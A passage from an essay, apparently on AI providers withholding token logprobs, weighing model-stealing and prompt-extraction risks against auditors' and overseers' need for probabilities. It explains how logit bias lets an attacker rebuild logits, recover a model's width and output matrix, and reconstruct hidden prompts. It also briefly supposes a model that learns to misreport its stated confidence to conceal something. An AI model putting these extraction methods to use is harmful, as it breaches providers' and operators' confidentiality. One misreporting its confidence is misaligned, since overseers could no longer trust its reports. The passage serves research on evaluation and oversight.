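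The reasons these posts give for hiding reasoning text also apply to the logprobs of the reasoning tokens, since a list of tokens with their logprobs contains the full text. The posts don't directly explain why a company would withhold the logprobs of the visible answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), written by outside researchers, says the risk of copying gives providers an incentive to obscure token probabilities. That is plausible, given how much the probabilities reduce noise, but it is an inference about the providers' motives.

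### Recovering the architecture and hidden prompts

Logprobs can also reveal facts about the model. The logits are the product of the output matrix $W$ and a hidden state with $d$ numbers, where $d$ is much smaller than the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $d$ is 4,096, every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than 4,096 such lists can find that only 4,096 of them are linearly independent, and that number is the width of the network.

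Commercial interfaces return only the top few logprobs, but some also let customers add a number $b$ to the logit of a chosen token, a feature called logit bias. Raising an unlikely token $i$ this way brings it into the list. If $r$ is a token that stays in the list unchanged, and $p'$ is the distribution after the bias, then

$$\ln p'_i - \ln p'_r = z_i + b - z_r$$

The sum in the softmax cancels, and subtracting $b$ leaves the original gap between the two logits. An attacker can rebuild the full list of probabilities by repeating this across the vocabulary.

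Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this approach on OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they recovered the whole output matrix of two small models, Ada and Babbage, up to certain mathematical symmetries. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its full output matrix would cost less than $2,000. The output matrix is only one of many layers, so recovering it falls far short of copying the model. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One defence is to stop logit bias from affecting the logprobs that customers receive, but the paper also describes slower attacks that need logit bias and no logprobs.

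*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same weakness and notes that it could also help customers. Each model's output matrix restricts its logits in a distinctive way, so a customer who can reconstruct full lists of logits, the same information the attack uses, can check which model is answering and whether the provider has updated it.

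An operator's hidden prompt is also at risk, because it affects the next-token distribution. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from that distribution. For Llama 2 7B, it recovered 27% of the prompts word for word. Hiding the probabilities gives only partial protection. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that an attacker can also recover prompts from ordinary replies.

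The timing suggests that architecture theft was not the main reason for the recent withdrawals. Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI sixteen months after Carlini and colleagues published their attack, so it evidently thought it could offer them safely. OpenAI has not tied its restriction to secrecy, and one of its error messages, quoted in the forum thread, states only that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

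Part of the explanation may be technical. In its guide, OpenAI also tells programmers to remove the temperature and top-p settings when reasoning is on, and these reveal much less about a model than logprobs do. DeepSeek refused logprob requests for R1 even though it had no distribution to protect, since it had published the weights and showed users the reasoning. Developers may not want to support a feature whose numbers are hard to interpret after a long chain of thought. This is also a guess, but it fits DeepSeek's behaviour better than the distillation explanation does.

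### The case for giving auditors more

O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning hurts ordinary customers, who pay for the reasoning tokens. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, and without it a bad process can run longer before anyone notices. Losing logprobs adds to this problem, because a customer who sees neither the agent's reasoning nor the tokens it nearly chose can judge it only by its actions.

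The argument is stronger for auditors because other people rely on their conclusions. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests of inputs and outputs alone can miss failures and give misleading results. With more access, auditors can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, examine a model's internal workings and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Logprobs help with the search because they give a graded score even when every reply is a refusal.

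The EU published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. The safety chapter calls for independent experts to evaluate the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. For monitoring after release, it calls for developers to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, if these exist, but it does not include logprobs in that access.

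Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what this means in practice. They propose three levels, which combine black-box, grey-box or white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. Their middle level could include logprobs, but "grey-box" covers so many kinds of access that an evaluator who needs logprobs would benefit from having them named in the agreement. The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a model itself and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

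The usual objection to giving evaluators access is that their staff might take information to a competitor, or a thief might steal their login details. Casper and colleagues answer that developers could let auditors run tests remotely without handing over the weights, or admit them to secure rooms on the company's premises. Auditors could also have legal duties of confidentiality, as they do in other industries. Charnock and colleagues likewise think that safeguards can probably reduce the risks enough.

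Giving logprobs to a properly supervised evaluator seems to carry little risk. Copying a model takes a great many exchanges, and an evaluation with 1,000 prompts would involve about 1/16,000 as many as Anthropic counted in the campaigns against Claude. The extra information in the logprobs would not make up the difference. A developer could limit and log requests, and could refuse logit bias, which would remove the cheapest way to extract the output matrix. The risk is greater for unreleased models, where even a few results may be commercially sensitive, and for versions without safeguards, whose replies may themselves be dangerous.

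A developer unwilling to release logprobs could run the evaluator's monitoring program on its own servers and return only the scores. The evaluator would then have to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right model. If the developer does return logprobs, the evaluator can check them against sampled text. For example, if the interface gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.44 as the first token, about 44 of 100 replies should start with it when the evaluator samples at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. This check would expose large falsifications, but a change from 0.44 to 0.40 would usually go undetected.

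### Substitutes for the full distribution

Overseers without full access to the probabilities can use several partial substitutes. The table shows what each would reveal about the word "unsafe" in the bridge example if the model's true probability for it were 0.44 or 0.0001.

| What the overseer has | True probability 0.44 | True probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 logprobs | 0.44 | 0.0001 if the word is listed, otherwise an upper limit |
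| Logprobs rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| Probabilities rounded to the nearest 1% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 100 sampled replies | Usually between 0.34 and 0.54 | No sightings in 99% of tests |
| The model's stated confidence | A number that the model writes | A number that the model writes |
| An open model's score for the text | The open model's probability | The open model's probability |

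Repeated sampling needs no permission. For a model that reasons first, it is also the only practical way, even with full access, to estimate how often it gives each answer across its different lines of reasoning. But sampling is poor at finding rare answers, and the provider's settings can hide some of them completely. According to one user in the OpenAI thread, the interface once accepted only a top-p value of 0.98. If "safe" has a probability of 0.99, sampling at that setting drops every other token, so "unsafe" would never appear. The samples would accurately show how the service behaves for customers, but not what the model might do if the provider changed the setting.

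Outsiders also can't easily resample from the middle of a response, the method Bigelow and colleagues used to find the points where an answer was decided. O'Shei reports that if a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface drops the protected reasoning that came after it. An outsider therefore can't change one step and see how the same line of reasoning would have continued. They have to start again from the beginning, which costs more and mixes the effect of the change with the randomness of a new chain of thought.

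The easiest substitute for token probabilities is to ask the model for its confidence. In tests by Asad and colleagues, this stated confidence often detected deceptive answers better than token probabilities did. But the overseer cannot learn from it which alternatives the model nearly chose. The stated number is also sampled text, so a model that had learned to conceal something could learn to misreport its confidence too.

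An overseer can also have an open model score the text of a closed one. If $p$ is the closed model's distribution and $q$ the open model's, the average surprisal that the overseer measures is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the closed model's entropy, which the overseer wants to know. The second is the divergence between the two models, and the overseer cannot separate the two terms. Suppose the closed model is the confident model B from the bridge example, and the overseer scores its answers with model A. The average surprisal is 0.68 nats, of which only 0.11 is B's entropy. An open model more similar to the closed one would give a more accurate estimate, but training one on the closed model's outputs is distillation, which the providers prohibit.

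Top-k logprobs lose much less. Several of the error monitors described earlier need only about ten per token, and logprob tracking also works with such a list. The list also limits how probable the omitted tokens can be. None can be more probable than the last token listed, and together they can't exceed the remaining probability. If the top 20 add up to 0.9998, a forbidden command that starts with any other token has a probability of at most 0.0002 at that position. An overseer with a list of forbidden commands could use this limit to rule out all but very rare violations, as long as each command has a known first token.

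The effect of rounding depends on whether the provider rounds probabilities or logprobs. Rounding probabilities to the nearest 1% turns anything below 0.5% into zero, which includes nearly all the rare behaviour a safety tester would look for. Rounding logprobs to the nearest 0.1 changes each probability by at most about 5%, however small it is. This would barely affect entropy monitors, but it would make the output matrix harder to steal, because stealing it requires precise values. The errors build up, however, when an overseer adds logprobs over a long response. Over 200 tokens, independent rounding errors would typically change the probability of the whole response by a factor of up to about 1.5, and any importance-sampling weight computed from it would be off by the same factor. Rounding would also hide most changes to a model that move its logprobs by much less than 0.1, so logprob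 tracking could no longer detect a single step of fine-tuning.
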